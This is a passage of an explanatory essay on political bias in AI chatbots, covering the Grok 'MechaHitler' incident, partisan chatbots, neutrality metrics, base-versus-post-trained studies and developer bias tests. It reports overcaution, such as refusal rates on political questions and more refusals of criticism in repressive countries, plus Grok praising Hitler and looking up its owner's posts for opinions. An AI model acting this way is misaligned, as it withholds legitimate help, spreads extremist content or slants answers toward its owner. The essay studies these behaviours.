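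Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused its replies and apologised. The company said, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that a code update on the night of July 7 had made Grok depart from its intended behaviour. According to The Decoder, the update had brought back outdated instructions to match the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI removed the code and rebuilt the system. But Willison searched the history of the published prompts for one of the instructions that xAI blamed, that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and could not find it, so the public record was incomplete.

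A company cannot precisely set in advance the political effect of a short instruction to distrust the media. On July 11 xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on July 15 it brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" to two within three days. By July 11 the updates had moved more than half of its answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

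The new Grok 4 model had another fault. SpaceDaily reported that when the news agency AFP asked it whether humans should colonise Mars, it began by looking up Musk's posts, although no published instruction told it to. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to ask for "independent analysis" that did not rely on the beliefs of Musk or xAI. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* notes that the line about politically incorrect claims stayed. This episode is good evidence for the third position, because Grok supplied its owner's opinion where xAI had specified none.

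xAI also sells businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and the Times found its answers much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. That is strong evidence that the instructions caused the slant in the public version. It does not show that Grok is neutral without them, because the business version has been through post-training adjustments like its rivals.

In early 2026 Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as "BASED", internet slang for unapologetically outspoken. Attack of the Fanboy reports that he praised it for answering "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land. ChatGPT and Claude said yes, and Gemini called the question complex. Tests of recent versions do not agree on what the retuning has achieved:

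- Barmettler found that Grok 4.20 voted No in 45 of the 48 Swiss referendums, and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. That looks more like dislike of change than a right-wing lean.
- The Financial Times found that Grok nudges its users toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge theirs toward the centre-left, according to Hvylya.
- In the Washington Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave more left-leaning ones. On trans rights it took only the right-leaning side, which is also Musk's.

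### Openly partisan chatbots

Some companies have given up on neutrality and sell chatbots with a declared political outlook. Fisher and colleagues see some merit in this. Newspapers with different politics can together produce a fairly balanced press, and a range of biased chatbots might do the same, as long as users know each one's bias.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots in late 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Grok, and two from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. The researchers gave each chatbot the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz. They asked each question three times in fresh conversations, and insisted up to five times if a chatbot would not choose an answer.

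The mainstream chatbots that answered leaned left, much as they had in a 2024 study by David Rozado. Gemini never answered, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

Arya scored as the most conservative of the seven on both tests. It rated Democrats 20 and Republicans 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, while nearly all the others gave each party 50 or declined. It also changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions and sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets in every answer, but scored left of centre on both tests. Its answers come from Perplexity, an outside AI search service, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except the sources.

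These results weaken the idea that users can choose a bias they like. Someone who picked Truth Search for its politics would get left-leaning answers with conservative citations. In the Washington Post's test the following year, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or Arya's training may affect the options it picks on a quiz more than what it writes at length. Brookings opposes partisan chatbots in any case, arguing that they would polarise the public further.

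### Degrees of neutrality

The best reply to the third position is that some settings are fairer than others, even if perfect neutrality is impossible. Similarly, every map of the Earth distorts it, but mapmakers can measure and reduce the distortion. Fisher and colleagues accept this themselves, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the idea into a measurement. They ask people on each side of an issue how far they approve of an answer. They set aside any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among those left, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap:

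y* = the answer y that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval, from 0 to 1. The inferior answers are set aside first because an answer that nobody approves of would also have a gap of zero.

The researchers had 7,434 Americans rate answers to 20 disputed questions of value, such as gun control and school vouchers. The participants did not know which model had written each answer.

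| Answers | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers were as balanced as answers written under an instruction to give each side a paragraph, but both liberals and conservatives liked them less. By this measure, xAI had closed the gap in approval between the two groups mainly by losing liberals' approval. The instruction closed the gap while keeping approval high, so "every setting is political" is a poor excuse for leaving GPT-5.4's default as it was.

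The measure also depends on value judgements. Stray and colleagues had to decide which questions to include, what the sides were and whether to count them equally, and they left out purely factual disputes. Some participants rejected the premise that both sides should count equally. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points when an answer gave both sides instead of only theirs, and one participant wrote that school vouchers do not have two sides. Stray defends equal treatment on the grounds that it reflects the equal dignity of the people who disagree, whatever their ideas are worth. This is a moral position, though many people on both sides could accept it.

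### Common ground with developers and critics

Those who deny that any setting is neutral agree with the developers that somebody has to adjust a model before it is fit for public use, and that doing so doesn't prove bad faith. But they object when OpenAI calls a slant a "bug", because the word implies that there is a correct setting to restore. In their view, OpenAI can only choose a different setting and give reasons for it.

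Those who argue that no setting is politically neutral ask, as Andreessen and the critics do, whose values a model should have. Hagendorff also believes, like the critics, that the companies' training pushes models to the left, and he expects this to continue for as long as the companies train for harmlessness and honesty. He disagrees with the critics about whether anyone should stop it.

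## Does the slant come from the data or from the adjustments?

Hagendorff and the critics blame the companies' own training for the left lean, but two companies that wanted less left-leaning models have blamed the internet. In December 2023, Elon Musk answered a complaint about Grok by saying that the internet, its source of training text, "is overrun with woke nonsense", as Press Herald reported. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and attributed this to "the types of training data available on the internet", in an announcement quoted in 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right*.

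Both companies had a reason to prefer that explanation, since it puts the fault with the millions of strangers who wrote the training text and not with their own staff. If a base model already leans left, the slant came from that text, which somebody at the company chose, and not from raters or rule-writers. If the slant appears only after the base model is turned into a chatbot, then the sample answers, ratings or instructions produced it, whether or not anyone intended it.

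### Comparing a model before and after adjustment

Researchers can ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions and compare the answers. They can do this only with models whose weights are public, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

Base models often respond to a question with something other than an answer, which makes any political lean they have look weaker. Suppose a base model takes the left-leaning side in 70% of the responses that make sense, but half of its responses are rambling text that a marker splits evenly between left and right. Its measured score will be 60%. If further training taught it to answer properly and changed nothing else, the score would rise to 70%. The lean would appear to have doubled, from 10 points above an even split to 20, even though it had not changed.

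The label "base model" can also mislead, because some effects of one model's adjustments may pass into the next model's pretraining. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, used its earlier chat models to filter the pretraining text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it, according to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026).

### Taking sides between countries

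The strongest evidence against Musk's and Meta's explanation concerns international disputes. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models, each from a different developer, with their post-trained versions. They wrote 79 short scenarios about a conflict between two countries and filled in the names from 28 pairs drawn from eight countries. In one, a military aircraft strays into another country's airspace and that country shoots it down. The model had to pick which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Each country took both roles and was named both first and second, so that a habit of picking the first name would cancel out. The main results use the 31 scenarios for which the models usually answered the two questions consistently.

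Bladon and Bent measured how strongly a model favoured China in log-odds:

log-odds = ln( P(China) / P(other country) )

P is the probability the model gives to each answer, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exp in the tuning formula. Log-odds of zero mean no preference. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so +3 means odds of roughly 20 to 1 in China's favour. The percentages in this table are the log-odds of the four Chinese-made models, converted into the chance of siding with China.

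| Model and developer | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) |

Three of the four Chinese models moved toward China. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, moved against it by 0.72 to 2.04 points. So six of the seven moved toward their maker's side, if a shift against China counts as a move toward the Western side.

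Six of the seven models moved toward their maker's side, but seven models are too few to rule out luck. If each had moved in a random direction, a split at least that uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. A second test, which also uses the size of the shifts, puts the figure at 3.2%, but Qwen's very large shift contributes a lot to that result. Two of the six matches are also doubtful. GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some training on instructions, and Mistral's base model assigned almost no probability to either permitted answer. Without those two, four of the remaining five moved toward their maker's side, and luck would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

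The evidence that the adjustments caused the slant is much stronger for Qwen. Although Alibaba pretrained the base model mainly on Chinese-language text, that model showed no significant preference for China. The post-trained version favoured China in almost every type of dispute. When Bladon and Bent used invented countries, it favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and disfavoured "Bretherland", so its preference was not based only on what China had done in real disputes. Instructing the model to answer as neutrally as possible removed a little over half of the preference on the "more justifiably" question.

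Even Qwen's preference depends on the format. When Bladon and Bent let it write a sentence or two of reasoning first, its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country, and its log-odds fell to +0.84. A base model could also have preferences that a two-way choice does not reveal. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than the best commercial ones. The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where Chinese developers have the most reason to control the answers.

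Qwen's result supports the critics' claim that a developer can give a model a slant that its pretraining did not, but it is much weaker evidence about intent. Bladon and Bent write that training for helpfulness or harmlessness could have shifted the preference as a side effect, and that they cannot tell from their data whether this happened or the shift was deliberate. The distinction in their paper's title is also odd, because the sample answers and ratings used in post-training are data too.

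### Reward models that are not blank

The finished model might be slanted even if the raters were balanced, because a reward model inherits some of the values of the language model it is built on. Christian and colleagues tested this by giving ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having each model score every item in its vocabulary as a possible reply. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Psychologists call these two groups of values agency and communion.

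The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in this way, before any training on ratings. To see whether ratings would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both, using identical preference data and settings. The gap narrowed only during the first third of training. When they varied the amount of data, the Llama and Gemma versions came close together only at roughly 100,000 pairs of answers, and Qwen still differed from both at that point. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group used a method that preserves more of the original model.

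None of this amounts to a left or right slant. On a second list of moral words, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care and fairness are especially liberal values in Hagendorff's scheme, so each family ranked a mix of liberal and other values higher. The method also relies mainly on one-word replies, which are very different from an answer about taxes.

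The study weakens one argument that chatbots are ideologically programmed. If identical ratings can produce models with different values, a critic cannot work out the raters' politics from the chatbot's answers alone. Values inherited from the base model might also explain some of the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models they had trained only to prefer true statements, although neither study tested that. Inheritance doesn't clear the companies of responsibility, because choosing a base model means choosing some of its values, and a developer can now measure those values beforehand.

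### Policy advice from base models and chatbots

For party politics, the most useful comparison is Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which covers 20 chat models and six base models. Because every way of measuring slant has its own faults, Rozado used four:

- He asked for 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, including energy, and had GPT-4o mini label them as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
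- He counted phrases that one party uses much more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for the Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for the Republicans.
- He measured how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.
- He gave each model three political quizzes, ten times each.

The chat models leaned left on all four measures. The base models leaned left more mildly on the first three and scored near the centre on the quizzes. When Rozado combined the measures, every base model scored as less slanted than the least slanted chat model.

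The simplest interpretation is that pretraining produces a mild left lean and the later training strengthens it. Rozado thinks this is likely, but he also considers that the later training might be entirely neutral, because base models produce so much incoherent text that their lean may only look mild, as in the 60% and 70% example. He tried to reduce this problem on the quizzes by first showing the base models some neutral questions with answers. The study also doesn't compare every chat model with its own base version, since nine of the chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are closed and outsiders cannot test their base versions.

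It isn't clear why base models would lean left. Rozado points to Wikipedia, journalists and academics, sources that tend to be left of centre in several Western countries, but notes that their writing is probably a small part of the training text. He suggests that in the later stages of training, annotators may follow the norms of their culture or label answers as they think their employer would like.

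### Larger models and larger leans

Size offers a less direct clue. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave a handful of open chat models the 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government agency's quiz that matches voters with parties. They turned each model's matches into seats in an imaginary parliament and calculated the average position of a seat:

θ = Σ(p × n) / Σn

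Here n is a party's number of seats and p is its position, from −1 for the leftmost party to +1 for the rightmost. On average, models with 7 or 8 billion weights were 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion were 14% left, and the largest were 22% left. The parliament Germans actually elected in 2025 was 37% to the right on the same scale.

The scale follows the seating order in the German parliament, which puts the Greens exactly in the middle. A parliament made up only of Greens would score zero, so the percentages are not a good measure of how far left a model is. They are more useful for comparing models with each other, but there were few models of each size.

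Exler and colleagues suggest that biased training text is a plausible cause. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also found a stronger lean in larger models, and proposed that they absorb subtle political patterns in their training text better than small ones do. But a larger model may also learn more from the sample answers and ratings used to adjust it. Ruling out either explanation would require testing base models of each size, and Exler and colleagues tested only chat models.

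Some of the apparent growth in slant may also reflect better comprehension. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models that responded to the format of a question and ignored its content landed near the centre. A very small model may therefore look moderate because it barely engages with the statements.

### What changed inside Llama

In *The Neutral Mask*, political scientist Wendy Tam examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers as it processes text. Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in those numbers along which Republican tweets tend to score higher than Democratic ones. She then gave the base and post-trained versions of the model the same 84 sentence openings and compared their scores.

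The base model's scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25 and the post-trained model's from −0.01 to 0.39, a range less than a quarter as wide. The base model took different sides on different topics, continuing "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described the health policy neutrally and introduced a summary of the main arguments about abortion. In this model, on this kind of prompt, the adjustments made the answers less partisan, which is the opposite of what the critics allege.

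Tam also altered the models' internal numbers as they wrote. When she pushed the numbers toward a feature associated with attacks on President Biden, the base model called the federal government's diversity programmes "a joke", but the post-trained model's answer stayed balanced. In earlier work, however, amplifying the whole partisan direction made the post-trained model reverse its stance on some prompts. Tam concludes that the training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it, and that something else, such as hints about a user's politics, might reconnect it.

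The first half of that conclusion rests on indirect evidence that the base model has the same structure. Tam found the direction in the post-trained model, so she can compare how widely the base model's scores are spread but cannot read them as Republican or Democratic. Partisan structure is also not a slant in itself, because a model has to represent how Republicans and Democrats differ to write a good essay for either of them, as Epstein wanted ChatGPT to do.

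### Why the results can all be true

Bladon and Bent blame post-training while Christian and colleagues blame pretraining, but their findings may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. There need not be one common cause behind a model's answers on whether China was justified in a border clash, whether "freedom" is a greater thing than "love" and what America should do about energy, and the way it finishes a sentence about abortion. A preference for particular words may come from patterns across billions of sentences, which would make it hard to shift, while a habit of siding with one country could be easier to change with a modest number of sample answers.

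Even in party politics, the slant researchers measure depends on the task they give the model. Rozado ranked Llama 3 8B Instruct in the middle of his left-leaning chat models, while Tam found the 3.1 version of the same size balanced. Her prompts let the model list both sides, but a request for policy recommendations makes it choose some policies over others. A developer could train a chatbot to give both sides of the abortion debate and find that it still consistently prefers wind farms to gas plants.

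### Tracing the slant through an open model

A more complete answer requires the training data as well as the weights. The developer of OLMo 3 has published both, along with saved versions of the model from several stages of training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label a sample of OLMo 3's training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

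| Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Late pretraining, on filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Sample answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Both sides of the dispute can find support in this table. The internet text leans left, as Musk and Meta said, but the material for the later stages leans much further left, even though less of it is political. In a test on news articles, the labelling missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

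Ceron and colleagues also asked each version of OLMo 3 to respond to 239 policy statements from European voting quizzes. In each of eight policy areas, such as migration and environmental protection, the base model leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though less strongly. Across those areas, the positions in the pretraining text correlated with the base model's at about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The positions in the sample answers correlated with those of the version trained on them at 0.96.

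A correlation based on eight policy areas is imprecise and doesn't establish a cause. It also can't show which stage mattered most here, because the datasets all lean the same way and any of them would correlate with the model. To separate the effects of the stages, researchers have to change the data and train again.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on answers to 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagreed. The sets of answers ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic, in steps of 10%. On the subjects covered in training, the models' answers were more one-sided than the training data. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, for example, the model gave the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time. The lean also spread to questions the training had not covered,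 though less strongly. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration but not the lean itself.

A six-to-one ratio in the sample answers could therefore matter a good deal, and a developer could produce a strong slant just by not checking the balance. However, Liu and colleagues trained only on opinion questions, while political documents make up less than 3% of OLMo's sample answers, so the effect in an ordinary chatbot may be much smaller.

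Training on ordinary sample answers can change the opinions a model expresses, even if the answers weren't collected to teach opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same small Llama base model on two popular collections compiled to teach models to follow instructions, then asked it questions such as whether to stop immigration. Training on WildChat, which consists of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, made neutral answers on immigration 38 percentage points more likely, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged but made answers in favour of immigration 15 points more likely. A developer who trains a model on WildChat would also be importing habits from OpenAI without having chosen them.

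Training on ratings changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues tried two common collections of preference pairs, in which the better and worse answers differed mainly in style and hardly at all in politics, so the models had little to learn about values. The researchers call the resulting changes minimal, though with one collection, two of the three training methods they tried increased support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. When they built pairs that did differ in politics, the effect depended on the training method, and direct preference optimization could strengthen an existing stance considerably.

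The training stage that introduces a slant may vary from model to model. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used the saved versions of OLMo to trace a different tendency, a preference for harmless options. In one version of the model, this tendency was absent after training on the sample answers and appeared abruptly during training on the preference pairs. It never appeared in a sister model whose preference pairs ranked the quality of reasoning instead of a chatbot's conduct. Whether ratings cause slant therefore depends on what the rated answers were about.

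### What a company would have to release

For a chatbot such as ChatGPT, saved versions from each stage of training would show when a slant appears, and the sample answers and ratings would show what the model was learning at the time. To find out why the raters preferred certain answers, outsiders would also need the raters' dated instructions and several people's ratings of the same answers. If raters with different politics agreed that one essay was better, its quality would be a more likely explanation than their political opinions.

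The most decisive test would be to adjust the same base model twice, once with the company's own data and once with a version balanced between left and right, and compare the two chatbots. Suppose the first chatbot leans left by 20 points and the second by 9. The imbalance in the adjustment data would account for about 11 points, and the other 9 would come from pretraining or some other part of the process. Both chatbots would answer questions properly, so the test avoids the incoherence that makes base models hard to measure. The company could already run this test, and outsiders could too if it released the base model and the adjustment data.

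Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) notes that most developers of major models do not disclose their specific datasets. Even Meta, which publishes Llama's weights, scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* for identifying the five largest sources of public data used to build its models. Outsiders therefore can't check Meta's claim that the slant comes from the training text.

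## Do chatbots treat the political sides unequally?

Outsiders can test a finished chatbot for unequal treatment even if its developer publishes no training data, but the result depends heavily on the test. In November 2025 Anthropic scored its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% for even-handedness, or answering matching requests from opposing political sides with similar depth, quality and willingness. Four months later, the same model refused 59% of requests to criticise the authorities in countries that punish such criticism, but only 16% in countries that do not, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Both results can be right, because Anthropic mainly compared the American left and right, while the Oversight Board compared countries.

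### Quizzes with fixed answers

Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from forced-choice tests, which make a model pick one of a few fixed answers, such as agree or disagree. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release, describes a typical Danish study from 2026. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on statements from Danish "candidate tests", questionnaires that candidates fill in before an election so that voters can see who agrees with them. The researchers placed each model on one scale from economic left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Every model landed at the centre or to the left of it, near parties such as the Social Democrats.

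*The Neutral Mask* pointed out that a model that can only agree or disagree cannot show balance. Suppose three chatbots respond to ten statements, and each left-leaning pick counts as −1 and each right-leaning pick as +1. A careful chatbot finds the two sides almost equally convincing every time but slightly prefers the left, so it scores −10. A chatbot that picks at random scores about 0, and so does one that takes extreme left-wing positions on five statements and extreme right-wing positions on the other five. The careful chatbot gets the most slanted score, even though it might write the fairest essays of the three.

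Adding a "neutral" option helps only a little, because a neutral answer can be a moderate opinion, a lack of opinion or a way of avoiding the question. The quizzes are still decent evidence that a lean exists, because answers from a model without one would favour the left on some statements and the right on others, and would be unlikely to favour the left in one country after another. They are poor evidence of how much that lean affects answers to ordinary questions.

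Brandl and her colleagues also ran an experiment in which a single pick is more realistic. They used real candidates' questionnaire answers to create fictitious voters, and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never gave the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the quiz scores. The recommendations don't show a simple left lean, since the Red–Green Alliance is on the far left and Liberal Alliance wants lower taxes and freer markets.

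When a chatbot names only the best match, a small preference for one party can shut out similar parties completely. Suppose 300 voters fit three neighbouring right-wing parties about equally well, and the chatbot rates the match at 36% for one party and 32% for each of the others. It would then recommend the first party to all 300 voters. Another possible cause is that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language sources and may have little information about Danish parties. Either way, the advice serves voters poorly, and Brandl advises against using chatbots to decide how to vote.

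### Charged questions and the 0.01% figure

OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of everyday use and miss bias in how a model frames an answer. In October 2025 it published its own test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. In the set about the border with Mexico, for example, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative question begins "Our country is being invaded".

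GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- echoing and amplifying the stance in the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user had not asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

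Scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. This reduction is relative, so a 30% cut from GPT-4o's score would leave about 0.075. Even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so some of the remaining score may reflect strict grading. When bias appeared, it was usually a personal opinion, lopsided coverage or amplified emotion. Refusals were rare, unlike in the ChatGPT of 2022.

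The overall score does not show which side benefits, since encouraging an angry conservative would raise it as much as encouraging an angry liberal. When OpenAI compared the versions of each question, charged liberal questions pulled answers further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did, across all the model families. This would be expected if the models leaned left and were more willing to go along with a liberal user.

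The wording of the questions could also explain some of the difference. In the border example, the liberal version accuses the government of racism and mentions dying children, while the conservative version asks why the military isn't making the border safer. If the liberal questions were more heated on average, they might shift even a neutral model's answers more than the conservative questions would. OpenAI could check this by having people from both parties rate how heated each question is, then comparing only questions with similar ratings.

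OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT use, and estimated that under 0.01% of all responses showed any signs of political bias. That figure counts every answer ChatGPT gives, including recipes, computer code and help with homework. OpenAI acknowledges that it is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. Someone who wants to know how often political answers are biased has to divide by the share of answers that are political:

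biased share of political answers = biased share of all answers / political share of all answers

If fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers are politically biased, and 1% are about politics, then fewer than 1% of the political answers are biased. If only 0.1% are about politics, that limit rises to 10%, and at 0.02% it rises to 50%. These shares of political answers are hypothetical, and OpenAI would have to publish the real one for readers to learn much about political conversations from the 0.01% figure. Many people could also be affected, since 0.01% of a billion answers is 100,000.

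### Matched requests from opposing sides

Anthropic's test, published a month later, compares how a model handles the same task for each side. A pair might be a request to argue for Democratic health policy and another to argue for the Republican alternative. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. Alex Epstein's request for an essay in favour of fossil fuels would fit this design if paired with a request for an essay against them. Phan and colleagues also use paired topics in a benchmark.

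Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. If a model wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair would get a low score.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
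| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considers the top four roughly equal. The comparison is less fair because Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while Gemini and GPT-5 had no system prompt, though Gemini still came first. GPT-5's score may not match what ChatGPT users see, since OpenAI adds its own system prompt there.

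Anthropic also measured how often an answer acknowledged the other side's view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35% (corrected from the 28% Anthropic first published), Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, in 9% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. A high rate of acknowledgement is not always good, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to concede points to the other side. Tim Boucher made this complaint about his essay on fossil fuels.

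Like OpenAI's overall score, the even-handedness score doesn't show which side got worse answers. Llama 4's 66% indicates only that many pairs of prompts got unequal answers. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so someone else could count how often each side got the worse answer.

Anthropic continued to use the test in its September *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted customers, and Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards for the general public. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. If each pair simply passes or fails, that means about 23 failures out of 1,350 instead of 69. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gains came from requests for funny stories that argue for a political position and requests to persuade the user of one. Scores are now so high that the test can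 do little to distinguish between good models.

It also has a large gap, because it doesn't measure which policies a chatbot recommends. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, score 100%, and still recommend the tax to everyone who asks what the government should do.

### Answers when the user takes no side

In the Washington Post's June 2026 test of six chatbots, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer, according to The Decoder. The model supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, in which the government pays for everyone's care. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and arguments from both sides in the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most balanced, and it never gave only right-leaning arguments.

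The percentages in this test are all close to multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that the Post asked about 30 questions. If so, one answer is worth about 3 points, and the gap between Claude at 43% and Grok 4.3 at 40% is a single answer. The counts for GPT-5.5 and Gemini would be 24 and 2, a gap far too wide to be due to chance.

The Post's results look much worse for the companies than Anthropic's, but they put the developers in the same order:

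| Developer | Even-handedness on matched requests, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 94–95% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

If the rankings were random, the two tests would put the four developers in the same order only one time in 24. The match is limited evidence, because xAI and Anthropic are practically tied in both tests and the model versions differ. But it does suggest that the tests measure real differences between the companies' products, especially between Google's and OpenAI's.

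The levels differ because the tasks differ. GPT-5.5 may well write a good essay for either side when asked to, but argue for the left when no side is requested. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is "substantially more likely" than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, yet Opus 4.8 gave only one side's arguments in more than two-fifths of its answers to the Post. These findings can both be true if Opus 4.7 was even more one-sided, or if Opus 4.8 gives the other side's view more often in response to Anthropic's prompts than to the Post's questions.

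The Post's test is more relevant to a user who wants to know about a political issue, because most people who ask about the death penalty don't ask twice, once from each side, and compare the essays.

### The range of views a model will argue

A chatbot can also treat the sides unequally by arguing some positions only weakly or not at all. To find these limits, *POW* (2025) had models write short essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which covers economic and social questions. Each model wrote first without a role and then in eight roles with extreme politics, such as an economic right-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. On a sample of 248 essays, its ratings matched human judges' ratings about 90% of the time. The researchers then plotted each model's positions on a political map and calculated how much of the map they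 enclosed.

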